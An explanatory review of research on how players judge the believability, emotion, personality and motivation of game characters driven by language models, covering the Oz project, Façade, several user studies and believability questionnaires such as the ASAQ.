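# How players judge the emotion, personality and motivation of game characters driven by language models

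## What makes a game character believable, and how a language model plays one

A non-player character, or NPC, is a game character that no human controls, such as a shopkeeper, a guard or a companion who follows the hero. For most of the history of games, NPCs were scripted characters, meaning that writers finished every line they could speak before the game went on sale. Some newer games have language-model characters instead. The game passes the player's words to a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue the text it is given, and the model generates the character's answer during play. The makers of these characters usually hope that players will find them believable, which means that each one seems to players like a living individual with feelings, a personality and aims.

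Suppose a player reaches a river at dusk, finds a ferrywoman called Ilse coiling rope, and types, "Can you take me across tonight?" Ilse answers, "Not in this wind. I lost my last boat to a man in a hurry and I'm still paying for it. Come at dawn, and bring the fare." From this reply, most players will have some idea of what Ilse feels (bitterness, maybe some fear of the river), what she is like (blunt, careful) and what she wants (to clear the debt and keep the boat she has). She states only the loss and the debt, and the player infers the rest. If she had answered, "I am unable to take you across at this time", the plot would have continued the same way, but the player would have had almost nothing to infer from.

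### The illusion of life

The idea of a believable character is much older than computer games. *Metrics for Character Believability in Interactive Narrative*, by Gomes, Paiva and colleagues, traces it to the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, and then to the Walt Disney studio of the 1930s. Coleridge coined "suspension of disbelief" for the state in which a reader takes a supernatural character as real. Two Disney animators, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, later described the studio's methods in *The Illusion of Life* (1981), whose title became the field's stock phrase. On the first page they wrote of drawings that "appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition".

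Giving characters volition was the hard part. Thomas and Johnston recalled that before 1930 Disney's characters thought only in reaction to events. Mickey Mouse, for example, would see something, react, and look around for a way out. Then an animator drew the dog Pluto looking into the camera and snorting, and the animators were surprised to find that he had come to life. Loyall (1997) retells the story in *Believable Agents* and points out that the snort itself was unremarkable; it mattered because nothing had provoked it.

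Joseph Bates brought the idea into computing through the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University, which he led and which aimed to build stories where people could interact with the characters. In *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994), he defined a believable character as one that gives the illusion of life and so lets the audience suspend disbelief. He named well-timed, clearly expressed emotion as a central requirement. Loyall, his doctoral student, added that the character must also give a convincing portrayal of the personality that the audience expects "or come to expect". Believability therefore depends on who the particular character is. If Ilse turned chatty and generous the next morning for no reason, she would fail Loyall's test even if every line sounded lifelike. Expectation remains important in recent research. In *Breaking players' expectations*, Poivet, Pelachaud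 and Auvray (2025) define believability as the gap between what players expect and what they observe in the game.

*An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, by Mateas (1999), a third member of the Oz group, lists the requirements for believability that the group drew from the writings of animators and playwrights: personality, emotion, self-motivation, change over time, social relationships, and basic abilities such as reacting quickly and pursuing several goals at once. Mateas also argued that a character succeeds if the audience finds it believable, and that no measure that leaves the audience out makes sense. This is why most of the evidence on the subject consists of players' ratings.

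### Realism, honesty and passing for human

Mateas gives Bugs Bunny as an example of a character who is believable but not realistic. Loyall gives a more extreme example, the Flying Carpet from Disney's *Aladdin*, which has no eyes, limbs or head but still has a definite personality with its own goals and emotions. Realism can even make a character less believable. Thomas and Johnston thought that real deer in *Bambi* would have had so little acting potential that nobody would have believed in them as characters. Believability doesn't require intelligence either, since Elmer Fudd would no longer be the same character if he were clever.

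The everyday meaning of "believable" causes confusion. Bates explained that he did not mean "an honest or reliable character", so a smuggler who lies in every sentence can be believable in his sense. Gomes and colleagues advise against asking people directly how believable a character is, because anyone who has never heard of the illusion of life will misunderstand the question.

The most damaging confusion in games research is between a character's believability and player believability. *Platformer Level Design for Player Believability* (Camilleri, Yannakakis and Dingli, 2016) describes player believability as a character's ability to convince an observer that a human is controlling it. The 2K BotPrize contest tested this in a shooting game by giving participants a special weapon for marking opponents as human or machine. *Assessing Believability* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues) reports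 that in 2010 one human player was rated less human than all the programs because he had adopted a strategy aimed at the marking game itself. The result does not show whether anyone thought the characters had feelings.

Authors do not reliably separate the two senses of "believable". *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (2010) considers both but reserves the word for the illusion that a player is in control. Togelius and colleagues do separate them, but they hold that character believability implies very high realism and conclude that hardly any game of their day could aspire to it. By the Oz group's definition that is a mistake, since Bugs Bunny is believable without being realistic. The Oz definition also suits a character made of text, which has no appearance to make realistic. Such a character could pass for a human typing at a keyboard and still lack a distinct personality.

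### How a language model produces a line

There is no Ilse inside the model. Before each reply the game puts together a document, and the character exists in that document.

The model's input begins with the character prompt, which describes who the character is and what she wants. Ilse's might read: "You are Ilse, a ferrywoman of fifty. Last spring you lost a boat and you still owe the lender for it. You use few words." The game's code then adds the current situation, which here is dusk, high wind and a stranger with an empty purse. The dialogue history follows, with everything the two have said so far or as much of it as fits, and the player's new line comes last. The model processes all of this text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again, until it picks a token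 that marks the end of the reply. The game then shows the reply to the player and stores it in the history for the next round.

In this basic arrangement, the model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so whatever the game leaves out of the document is lost. If the history grows too long and the game drops the oldest part, Ilse may greet an old acquaintance as a stranger. The choice of tokens is also usually partly random, so two players who type the same question can get different answers, and two participants in a study may meet slightly different characters.

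Players read a character's replies but never its prompt, so describing a character as warm in the prompt does not guarantee that players will see warmth. In *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025), a virtual reality study, participants rated the AI-powered characters above 7.5 for behaviour, social relationships and intelligence, but only 6.16 for emotion, 5.74 for personality and 5.34 for agency. The developers had set the characters up to be sympathetic, warm, extroverted and enthusiastic, but participants reported that they perceived none of these traits.

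### Scripted characters and *Façade*

A scripted character avoids that gap because a writer has decided every word, but it can require too much writing. The usual form is a dialogue tree, in which the player picks from a short menu and each choice leads to another menu. If every turn offers three choices and no branches rejoin, ten turns make 59,049 different conversations. Mateas and Stern (2008), in *Writing Façade*, call this the combinatorial explosion. They contrast dialogue trees with chatterbots, which pick lines from a large pool by simple rules and use so little context that the conversation loses coherence.

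Mateas and Stern released *Façade*, a free game, in 2005. The player is an old friend of a married couple, Grace and Trip, whose marriage breaks down over drinks in about twenty minutes, and the player can type anything. *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* (Mateas and Stern, 2005) explains how hundreds of hand-written rules reduce the typed words to one or more of about 30 "discourse acts", such as praise, criticism or flirtation. A second set of rules interprets the act in context, so complimenting Grace on her decorating during a quarrel about it can count as taking her side. The program then selects and sequences exchanges between the couple from about 2,500 written in advance, each between one and five lines long, so it "is not generating sentences". Most of these exchanges exist in three to five versions to suit the tension in the room and the couple's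 current view of the player. The writing took about three person-years.

Mateas and Stern informally estimated that the program failed to understand the player about 30% of the time. A scholar writing on the blog Grand Text Auto (2008) described how a perfectly normal remark drew a reaction so unexpected that the writer began thinking about the structure of the system underneath. Loyall had warned that even a momentary lapse in consistency breaks the suspension of disbelief. As a partial remedy, Mateas and Stern made Grace and Trip self-absorbed, so that when the program could not interpret a remark and the couple ignored it, their rudeness seemed in character. Players seem to have forgiven much of this. *Towards Expressive Input for Character Dialogue in Digital Games* (Junius et al.) cites an evaluation by Sali and colleagues in which players enjoyed the typed version more than versions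 with menus, despite the breakdowns.

In *Façade*, every line suits Grace or Trip because someone wrote it for them, but the game may choose a line that doesn't fit what the player said. Language-model characters tend to have the opposite problem. Their replies usually fit what the player said, but nobody has checked that they suit the character. Ilse, for example, can answer a question about her boat sensibly but in a voice that isn't hers.

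### When there is no face or body to judge

Animators can use much more than words to convey a character. Thomas and Johnston counted the walk among their chief means of showing personality, and an actor adds voice and posture with little extra effort. Loyall observes that the writer of a computer character has no actor to rely on, a difficulty shared by animators and novelists, who must create a person from line drawings or words.

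Of the requirements for believability, emotion, personality and motivation can still show when a character exists only as text. Emotion can show in how a reply responds to what has just happened, personality in how Ilse's way of refusing a passenger differs from anyone else's, and motivation in what she brings up without being asked. That makes them natural criteria for judging such a character, though the early evidence that they matter to players is thin. Lyotard, one of the Oz group's first characters, was a housecat in a text-based world who could grow to like or dislike the person interacting with it. Loyall thought this growth made the cat more believable. He also noticed that people took more interest in the group's characters once they realised that many of the characters' actions came from their own drives. These are the builders' informal impressions. In *Start Your EM(otion En)gine*,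 Smith (2023) argues that NPCs with something like emotion should be more believable, because believable characters react fittingly to changing situations and emotion often drives such reactions in people, but this prediction needs testing.

Of emotion, personality and motivation, motivation looks the hardest for a language-model character to show. In the basic arrangement, the model produces a line only after the player has typed one, so Ilse can only react, much as Mickey Mouse did before 1930. She can mention her debt when someone speaks to her. For her to do something on her own initiative, like Pluto's snort, the game has to call the model when nobody has spoken.

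### Four terms from user studies

Since the audience decides, the evidence comes from experiments with players, and four terms come up constantly.

A **Likert item** is a statement that a respondent rates on a fixed scale from disagreement to agreement. One item that Gomes and colleagues propose is "<X> has a personality", where <X> is the character's name. A player might rate this statement 5 out of 7 for Ilse. The rating measures how strongly the player agrees, not how much personality Ilse has, and another player who agrees just as strongly might choose 6.

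A **within-subject study** deals with that problem by having each participant try every version. Poivet and colleagues made four silent videos from a military shooter, in which a civilian or a soldier either surrenders or attacks, and every participant rated the NPC in all four. A harsh rater scores all four harshly, so the videos can still be compared. But participants also learn as they go. Togelius and colleagues note that someone who has already seen a few computer-controlled characters may find the next one easier to spot, which is a good reason to vary the order.

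An **ablation** compares a system with a version of it that lacks one component. Suppose a designer deletes only the sentence about the lost boat and the debt from Ilse's character prompt. If players now agree less that Ilse has aims of her own, the sentence contributed to that impression. Comparing her with a scripted ferrywoman would not show this, because the two characters would differ in too many ways.

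A result is **statistically significant** if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as extreme. Say 20 players try both versions of Ilse and 15 find the one with the debt more believable. If the debt made no difference, each choice would be like a coin toss, and a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen about 4 times in 100. Researchers call this probability the p-value, and by convention they call a result significant when it is below 5 in 100. A split of 14 to 6 would not be significant, at about 12 in 100, but that would not prove the debt has no effect, since 20 players are too few to tell. With 2,000 players, a split of 1,060 to 940 would be clearly significant, but a designer might reasonably wonder whether a 53% preference justified the effort.

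## What players go by when they judge a character

Players have only Ilse's words and actions to go by, so when they call her believable, they are judging a character they have partly imagined.

*Cognitive Intervention and Reconciliation*, by Lee and Heeter, explains how players judge a character using schemas, the psychologists' term for networks of related ideas that people use to make sense of new things. A player who walks up to a ferry already has ideas about boatmen, villagers and game characters who hand out errands, and so expects certain things of Ilse, the ferrywoman, before she speaks. If her reply fits, the player adds the new details to their picture of her. If it fits badly, the player adjusts the picture, perhaps deciding that she is frightened. If it doesn't fit at all, the player has to form a new picture or fails to make sense of her.

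A player's picture of a character can be richer or poorer than the program behind it. Lee and Heeter use the scholar Wardrip-Fruin's names for these two errors. The Eliza effect, named after a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, occurs when a simple system seems complicated. The Tale-Spin effect occurs when a system does a lot of work that players never see, so the character seems simpler than it is. Three pages about Ilse's childhood will have this effect if they don't change what she says.

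Like Poivet and colleagues, Lee and Heeter define believability by the gap between expectation and experience, so a character with no gap is fully believable. Taken literally, that can't be quite right. A guard who repeats one line all day would count as fully believable, since players expect exactly that. And Pluto's snort made him seem alive because nothing had led up to it. So it matters which cues help players form expectations of a character, and when breaking those expectations makes the character more believable rather than less.

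### Switching features on and off

Loyall's list of requirements covers what a character should have, but not how much each item matters to an audience. In *What makes virtual agents believable?*, Bogdanovych, Trescak and Simoff (2016) tried to measure this by removing the items one at a time. Their characters were simulated Darug people, Aboriginal inhabitants of what is now western Sydney, going about their daily life in 1770. Forty-three people took an online survey that showed pairs of videos side by side, one with characters that had a certain feature and one with characters that lacked it. Participants picked the more believable video, then rated each one on a five-point scale from "Definitely Human" to "Definitely Artificial".

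To compare features, the researchers turned each rating into a score between 0 and 1. If r is the rating, with 1 for definitely human and 5 for definitely artificial, the score is

h = (5 − r) / 4

so "Definitely Human" gives 1, "Not Sure" gives 0.5 and "Definitely Artificial" gives 0. The average of these scores is the scene's believability index. The contribution of a feature is the index with the feature minus the index without it.

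Videos could not test whether a character is aware of its situation, so 22 other people talked to the characters by text in a virtual world. Eleven of them met characters that could take account of their surroundings, their own plans and the course of the conversation, while the other eleven met characters that could not. A research assistant controlled each participant's avatar and made sure that some of the questions were about these things.

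| Feature | Index with it | Index without it | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible physical limits | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| Awareness (text conversation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.49 | below 0.001 |
| Change | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.016 |
| Fitting social context | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.016 |
| Reacting to events | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.029 |
| Appearance of goals | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.165 |
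| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.049 |
| Personality | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.457 |
| Self-motivation | 0.27 | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.008 |

Each feature had only one pair of scenes, so the difference depends heavily on how obvious the fault was. Anybody would notice a villager with unlimited strength, but a woman picking berries without a distinct temperament doesn't look wrong. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of the features, even though physical limits are at the top and personality is near the bottom.

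The personality test compared two videos. In one, each of the women had one of the four classical temperaments (choleric, melancholic, sanguine or phlegmatic), and in the other none of them had a distinct personality. The temperaments had to come across through movement alone, without dialogue. Some participants also said they had marked scenes down for abrupt turns or slow animation, which had nothing to do with the feature being tested. The small difference for personality is therefore weak evidence about a character like Ilse, whose personality is nearly all in how she talks. The result for emotion is shaky because the survey tested fourteen features. Even if none of them had any effect, at least one would reach that level of significance about half the time.

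The self-motivation result is the weakest of all, though it seems to count against the Pluto example. Bogdanovych and colleagues could not think of a suitable Darug scene, so they used two Disney cartoon bulls, one that snorts before it charges and one that charges at the sight of red. The snorting bull was more believable to 26% of participants, and 62% saw no difference, which leaves about 12% for the other bull. Participants with a preference therefore favoured the snorting bull by roughly two to one. The result was significantly negative because the analysis counted "no difference" as a wrong answer and then compared the share of right answers with 50%. The index slightly favoured the other bull, but it was based on asking people how human the cartoon bulls were.

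The same scale is a problem elsewhere too. Asking whether a character is human or artificial measures something closer to player believability than to the illusion of life. Bugs Bunny, for example, would score badly on it. The awareness result still deserves attention because it is the only one from conversation and the difference is large. The index would have been 0.75 if everyone had answered "Probably Human", so the researchers' claim that people took the aware characters for human 76% of the time does not follow. For Ilse, this kind of awareness depends on what the game includes in the model's input.

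### What people say after two minutes of video

Personality looks far more important when researchers ask about it directly. In *What Do You Mean by Believable Characters?*, Lee and Heeter showed 161 students videos, each up to two minutes long, of eight NPCs from four role-playing games. The games were split evenly between newer and older titles and between high and low review scores, and each supplied one good character and one villain. After each video, the students rated statements such as "The personality of this character is convincing to me" and "I can clearly understand this character's motivations". They also answered four general questions about believability, such as whether the character was what they would expect.

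The personality rating correlated most closely with general believability, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Behaviour followed at 0.79 and appearance at 0.77. Goals and emotion also correlated strongly, but social relations only weakly, which may be because many of the characters in the videos stood alone. Lee and Heeter describe an experiment by Afonso and Prada (2009) in which players much preferred a game whose NPCs socialised with each other to a version where they did not.

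These correlations can't show that a convincing personality makes a character believable. A student who liked a character may have rated everything about it generously, and the ratings of personality and appearance correlated more closely with each other (0.83) than either did with believability. "Convincing personality" and "believable" may also be nearly the same question in different words. The Darug study has the advantage of being an experiment, but it used a poor way to show personality. Neither study settles how much personality matters in dialogue.

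Lee and Heeter also grouped the answers into three kinds of judgement. "Surface" believability, based on the character's looks and whether it seems right at first glance, averaged 3.53 out of 5. "Personal" believability, based on behaviour, personality and goals, averaged 3.34. "Predictable" believability, based on emotion, social relations and whether students could guess what the character would do elsewhere, averaged 3.09. They suggest that players pass through these as stages, because the later judgements take more thought and more time with the character. This is plausible, but each student answered only once per character, after a short video, so the scores don't show the order in which the judgements formed. Judging by the scores, a brief test will probably capture mostly first impressions.

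The time students spent on role-playing games did not significantly predict their believability ratings. This fits poorly with the theory of expectations, because students who played for many hours should have had quite different schemas for NPCs from students who never played. Perhaps both groups drew mainly on what they knew about people.

### Soldiers who surrender

Poivet and colleagues tested the effect of expectations directly by showing players NPCs that violated them. Players of a military shooter expect soldiers to attack and civilians to give up, so two of the four videos in the first experiment showed the reverse. The participants were 102 volunteers, 91 of them men, from the player database of the game company Ubisoft. They rated each NPC on a perceived intelligence scale and a nine-dimension believability scale.

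Ratings fell when an NPC's appearance and behaviour clashed. The clash accounted for 24% of the variation in how predictable the NPCs seemed, 22% in how coherent their behaviour seemed and 9% in how understandable it was. Some of this was expected, because making behaviour incoherent should lower ratings of coherence. More interestingly, the clash also accounted for 11% of the variation in how sensible the NPCs seemed and 6% in how responsible they seemed. Participants at least partly blamed the character, although they could have blamed the designers.

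In the second experiment, people played before they judged. Volunteers played two missions at Ubisoft, meeting ten NPCs in each, and were told to shoot only those they were very sure were enemies. For one group, soldiers always attacked and civilians always surrendered, while for another the reverse was true. A third group met a mixture, so uniforms did not predict who would attack. The researchers recorded how sure players were about whom they would shoot, how far away they were when they defeated an enemy, and their heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating that rises with arousal). Afterwards, everyone rated the same kind of videos as before.

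Players of the reversed game learned its rule, and after two missions they were more certain about whom to shoot than players of the mixed game, which had no rule. The physiological results were less clear. Skin responses were stronger in the mixed game than in the reversed one, but they did not differ significantly between the mixed and ordinary games, and heart rate did not differ between any of the games. Players of the ordinary game defeated enemies from further away than the other two groups, which suggests that they decided sooner.

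The video ratings suggest that a smaller gap is not always better. Participants again found the NPCs who broke the stereotype less sensible, less predictable and harder to understand, but this time they also rated them as more eye-catching and as having stronger personalities. The personality effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation, and it depended on what people had just played. Those who had met only stereotypical NPCs saw more personality in the ones who broke the stereotype, while those who had played the mixed game rated both kinds about the same. Surprising behaviour seems to reveal personality only when players have already seen a pattern that it breaks.

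### From shooting to talking

None of the NPCs in the shooter, the Darug simulation or the role-playing games used a language model, and those in the shooter expressed themselves by firing or giving up. Only the way players judge characters carries over to dialogue, and even that comparison needs some care.

A character's appearance may matter less than its behaviour. Poivet, de Lagarde and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of virtual agents’ hostility in video games*, found that NPCs conveyed hostility through their behaviour, but not significantly through their appearance. In text, a character's role in the story can set expectations much as a uniform does. *The influence of conversational agents’ role and behaviors on narrative experiences* describes a text game about a crime, in which players questioned witnesses and suspects who were either aggressive or cooperative. A hidden human operator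 controlled the style of the replies. Both role and style affected how intelligent and believable the characters seemed, with role having the larger effect, but only style influenced whom players accused. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, warn that what people hear about a game before they play also shapes their experience of it. A trailer that promises "living characters with real memories" can therefore raise players' expectations of those characters.

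Verberne notes in a recent student thesis at Leiden University that language models tend to invent information and to forget what they learned earlier in a conversation. Characters driven by them can therefore contradict themselves. Suppose Ilse says on Monday that she owes money for a boat, on Tuesday that she owes it for a horse, and on Wednesday that she has never been in debt. Her player, much like the people in the mixed game, has no pattern to rely on. If the comparison holds, the contradictions do further damage, because the player can no longer learn anything about her from later surprises. A consistent oddity should be much less harmful. If Ilse never carries red-haired passengers and never explains why, players will learn the rule and probably start wondering about it.

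This is an extrapolation from gunfights, and direct evidence is scarce. Rennick and Roberts noted in *Game Studies* that there are few analyses of which aspects of NPC dialogue break players' immersion.

### Is a more human character always more believable?

Bogdanovych and colleagues asked people to choose between "human" and "artificial", so their scale treats seeming human as part of being believable. Lee and Heeter disagree, arguing that a character with very simple features is often more believable than a detailed one. They cite an experiment by Nowak and Biocca (2003) in which a less human-looking image gave people a stronger sense of being in the virtual place than a more human-looking one did. The experiment didn't measure believability, so it is only indirect evidence for their view. The best-known argument on their side is the uncanny valley, the idea that robots become more appealing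 as they look more like people, but suddenly become repellent when the likeness is almost right. The evidence for this is mixed, and Lee and Heeter also mention a study in which people liked a robot double just as much as the man it copied.

Fluent speech may raise players' expectations of a text character, much as a realistic face does for an animated character. For example, players may expect a character that gives a witty answer to remember it ten minutes later.

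One useful way to test the claim is to give a character limits, which people have and software often seems to lack. Yang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intelligence and Knowledgeability of Virtual Agents*, had 24 students do a jigsaw of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* in virtual reality, next to a woman whose lines came from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. They varied how well she did the puzzle, which they called her intelligence, and how much she knew about the painting. She placed either every piece correctly or only about a quarter of them, and her prompt made her either an expert on the painting or someone who knew little about it and admitted it. Every student met all four versions, for five minutes each.

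The character's skill at the puzzle raised rapport from 4.01 to 4.81 and trust from 3.77 to 5.23 on seven-point scales, and made her seem slightly less uncanny. Knowing about art also raised trust, but had no significant effect on rapport or uncanniness. Five students said they enjoyed talking to the art expert, while four felt closer to the version who knew less. One of the four thought that saying "I don't know" made her more human-like, and that reciting a lot of facts made her "more robotic, like a Google Search". Another compared the expert to a mentor and the less knowledgeable version, when she was good at the puzzle, to a friend.

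The comparison is imperfect because the expert also talked at greater length and left less room for conversation, so students may have been reacting to the lectures rather than the expert's knowledge. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure believability directly. Still, the difference between the two kinds of limit would make sense if students judged the characters by what they expected of them. People don't expect a puzzle partner to know art history, so her ignorance of it did little harm, but they do expect her to notice when a piece doesn't fit.

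For Ilse, the ferrywoman, this suggests that she should handle a boat well and know almost nothing about court politics in the capital. But a language model has learned from text on nearly every subject, so unless the character prompt restricts her, she may explain compound interest or the causes of the French Revolution. Her knowledge would then fit her role as poorly as unlimited strength fits a villager.

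Refusals are a similar case, though none of these experiments isolated them. A ferrywoman who takes anyone anywhere at any hour would be more convenient for the player but less like a person. "Not in this wind" works because the player can trace the refusal to something about Ilse and her situation, such as having only one boat left. A polite person might also say "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," but it suggests a company's policy rather than anything about Ilse.

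Surprising behaviour is the hardest case for the claim. Real soldiers surrender, but players still found the surrendering soldier in the shooter less sensible and harder to understand than one who attacked, because soldiers in shooters don't usually surrender. Poivet and colleagues expect that the same behaviour would matter less in a post-apocalyptic game such as *Fallout*, where players are ready for people to act strangely. They advise designers to place an unexpected act after several expected ones. For example, Ilse could turn down three poor travellers and then, without explaining why, row a child across for free.

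## Choosing a questionnaire

Suppose a designer has written two versions of Ilse and asks players how believable each one is. One player might rate how human she sounds, another whether her story about the lost boat is true, and a third whether a real ferry would stop running in that wind. Gomes and colleagues warned about this ambiguity. *Empirical Investigations into the Believability of Robot Affect* goes further and argues that nobody has defined believability precisely enough for experiments, so researchers should replace it with several narrower notions.

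Most questionnaires on the subject now break believability into parts, which players rate separately. The choice of parts matters because a questionnaire with no statement about motivation can't show whether players think a character wants anything.

### Nine dimensions and a rule for comparing versions

Gomes and colleagues chose nine dimensions that people could report on without knowing any theory. For eight of them, players rate a Likert item. With Ilse's name filled in, the statements are:

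| Dimension | Statement |
|---|---|
| Personality | Ilse has a personality. |
| Awareness | Ilse perceives the world around her. |
| Coherence | Ilse's behaviour is coherent. |
| Understandability | It is easy to understand what Ilse is thinking about. |
| Change | Ilse's behaviour changes according to experience. |
| Social relations | Ilse interacts socially with other characters. |
| Visual impact | Ilse's behaviour draws my attention. |
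| Predictability | Ilse's behaviour is predictable. |

The ninth dimension, emotional expressiveness, works more like a quiz. At certain moments in the story, players see a list of basic emotions, such as anger and fear, and choose the one the character is mainly expressing. The score is how often they choose the emotion the system was meant to express. With six options, a player who guessed at random would be right about 17% of the time.

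To use this task with a language-model character, the designer has to decide beforehand which emotion a reply should express, because the basic arrangement doesn't record it. For example, the designer might write in Ilse's prompt that she is afraid when the wind rises. A list of basic emotions also doesn't include bitterness. And the task measures only how easy an emotion is to recognise. If Ilse said "I am afraid" in a flat voice, every player would answer correctly, but few would find her more lifelike.

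The best score for predictability is somewhere in the middle, because a completely predictable character seems mechanical and a completely unpredictable one seems incoherent. On a seven-point scale, an average of 4.2 would be better than either 1.5 or 6.5. For the other seven statements, more agreement is better.

Gomes and colleagues then give a rule for deciding whether version B is more believable than version A. All four of these conditions must hold:

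1. A is not significantly higher than B on any statement, leaving predictability aside.
2. B's predictability is not significantly closer to either end of the scale than A's.
3. Players recognise the character's emotions more often than they would by guessing.
4. B is higher than A on at least one statement other than predictability, or A's predictability is significantly closer to one end of the scale.

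The rule prevents a designer from declaring success when a new prompt gives Ilse more personality but makes her incoherent. However, it is easy to satisfy by accident. A study with very few players will usually meet the first two conditions because it can't detect harm from the new version. The fourth condition also gives B several chances to win. Suppose the two versions are identical, the designer counts only significant differences, and the seven ratings vary independently. B would still beat A on the ratings in about 14 studies out of 100, compared with 2 or 3 for a single rating. Real ratings tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

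None of the nine dimensions covers the character's aims, which is a serious gap for studying motivation. Understandability comes closest, but a smuggler with a secret plan should score low on it even though he has an aim. Gomes and colleagues also had only anecdotal evidence that people understood the statements. They proposed testing the statements on old Disney animations and Pixar shorts, which should score high on every dimension except predictability, but left this for later. Other researchers have used the statements anyway, including Poivet and colleagues in their study of surrendering soldiers.

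### Thirty-six statements from earlier studies

By 2023 there were so many variants of these questionnaires that researchers could hardly compare their results. In *Developing a Scale for Measuring the Believability of Virtual Agents*, Guo, Adamo and Mousas (2023) tried to combine them into a standard one. They collected 25 works published since 1997, the year of Loyall's thesis, and kept the 12 whose questions were detailed enough. They sorted the questions by topic, merged near-duplicates (four questionnaires had their own version of "has a personality") and dropped those that were rare or too specific, such as whether a character called Axo could feel embarrassment.

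The result is 36 statements, which players rate from 1 to 7. They cover eight dimensions: visual properties, behaviour, awareness, social relationships, intelligence, emotion, personality and agency. Three further statements cover overall believability.

For the four emotion statements, players rate whether the character was capable of having feelings, whether it expressed emotions, whether these were easy to understand, and whether they suited the context. Personality has one general statement and one for each of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. For those five, players rate whether the character was "extraverted and enthusiastic", "sympathetic and warm", "dependable and self-disciplined", "emotionally stable" and "open to new experiences". For agency, they rate whether it seemed to have self-awareness, acted without input from others, and "seemed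 to have its own goals".

Guo and colleagues recommend using all 36 statements where possible, in random order, straight after each version. They allow researchers to leave out statements that don't apply. Researchers can omit the three about appearance if Ilse exists only as text, and the three about other characters if she is alone at the river. Omitting both sets leaves 30 statements.

Guo and colleagues wrote that the scale "awaits validation", and no validation study seems to have followed. The way they built it shows which questions researchers have liked to ask, but popular questions can still be poor ones, as the three overall statements show. The first is that the character was believable, which brings back the original ambiguity. The second is that it behaved like a real person, but a character like Bugs Bunny can be believable without doing so. The third is that the player enjoyed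 the interaction.

These general statements can also give a flattering result. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance*, the virtual reality study in which players missed the characters' warmth, used this scale. Overall believability averaged 7.69 out of 10, but the total across all dimensions was only 6.67. With only the general statements, the developers would not have seen the low scores for personality and agency.

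### The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire

Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) describe a much more thoroughly tested questionnaire in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*. It is meant for any chatbot, robot or virtual character that people interact with socially. They started from the studies presented at a leading conference on virtual agents between 2013 and 2018, where 81 studies used 89 questionnaires to measure 189 supposedly different things. Of those questionnaires, 76% appeared in only one paper.

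With help from a group of more than 100 researchers, they reduced the 189 to 19 constructs, the things a questionnaire tries to measure, such as trust or coherence. Some constructs have several parts, so there are 24 scores. The long form has 90 statements, usually three to five for each score, and the short form has 24, one for each score. People rate every statement from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree).

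Experts wrote 431 candidate statements, and several rounds of testing cut them down to 90. In one round, 20 experts read the definition of a construct and picked which two of four statements belonged to it. In another, 532 people each watched a 30-second video of somebody interacting with one of 14 agents, then rated that agent. The researchers checked that ratings of statements about the same construct varied together, and separately from ratings of statements about other constructs. A questionnaire trimmed to fit one set of answers will fit those answers well, so they repeated the check with 534 new people and 15 new agents and found the same structure.

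They also reported Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer statements that should measure the same thing. If k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them, alpha is approximately

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so it rises when the statements agree more closely and when there are more of them. Alpha was 0.86 for the agent's emotion, 0.70 for its intentionality (whether it seems to act deliberately) and 0.60 for the presence of a personality, which tied for the lowest of all 24. Part of the reason is that personality has only three statements while emotion has five. By the formula, the average correlation is about 0.33 for personality and 0.55 for emotion, and five personality statements that agreed no better than the present three would reach about 0.71. In practice, a designer who cares mostly about Ilse's personality will get a noisier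 measurement than one who cares about her emotions, and will need more players to make up for it.

The name of the construct "Agent's Believability" is misleading. The full list of statements, *Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire*, by Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, shows that it is mostly about whether the agent looks and behaves like a human or like something in nature. Two of its statements are "[The agent] is alive" and "A human would behave like [the agent]". This is right for some purposes. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) compared two versions of a virtual child for child-helpline training, and used the parts on human-like and natural behaviour as its measure of believability. Helpline trainees presumably need a child who behaves like a real one. But a talking rabbit in a comedy would score badly even though it doesn't need to be realistic. The constructs for personality, emotion,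 intentionality and coherence are closer to the illusion of life than "Agent's Believability" is.

Fitrianie and colleagues advise most researchers to use the long form for the constructs they care about and the short form for the rest. For Ilse, that would mean 12 statements on personality, emotion and intentionality and 21 on everything else. Some of the statements players rate will sound strange in a game, such as "Ilse and I have a strategic alliance" and "I will use Ilse again in the future".

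The short form alone is a poor choice for studying personality. Before the tests, three experts predicted which agents would score high on each construct. Their predictions correlated at 0.61 with ratings from the long form's three personality statements, but at only 0.38 with ratings from the short form's single statement. The short form also needs more players. If each player meets only one version, detecting a medium-sized difference on any construct takes up to 154 players per version with the short form and 116 with the long one.

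#### What counts as a high score?

An average personality score of 1.2 is hard to interpret without other agents' scores for comparison. Fitrianie and colleagues therefore published the ratings of the 29 agents from their video tests, so that researchers can report what percentage of those agents scored lower than their own agent. The set includes Siri, the toy Furby, a zombie and Samantha, the operating system from the film *Her*. Samantha's total score was higher than those of at least 90% of the set.

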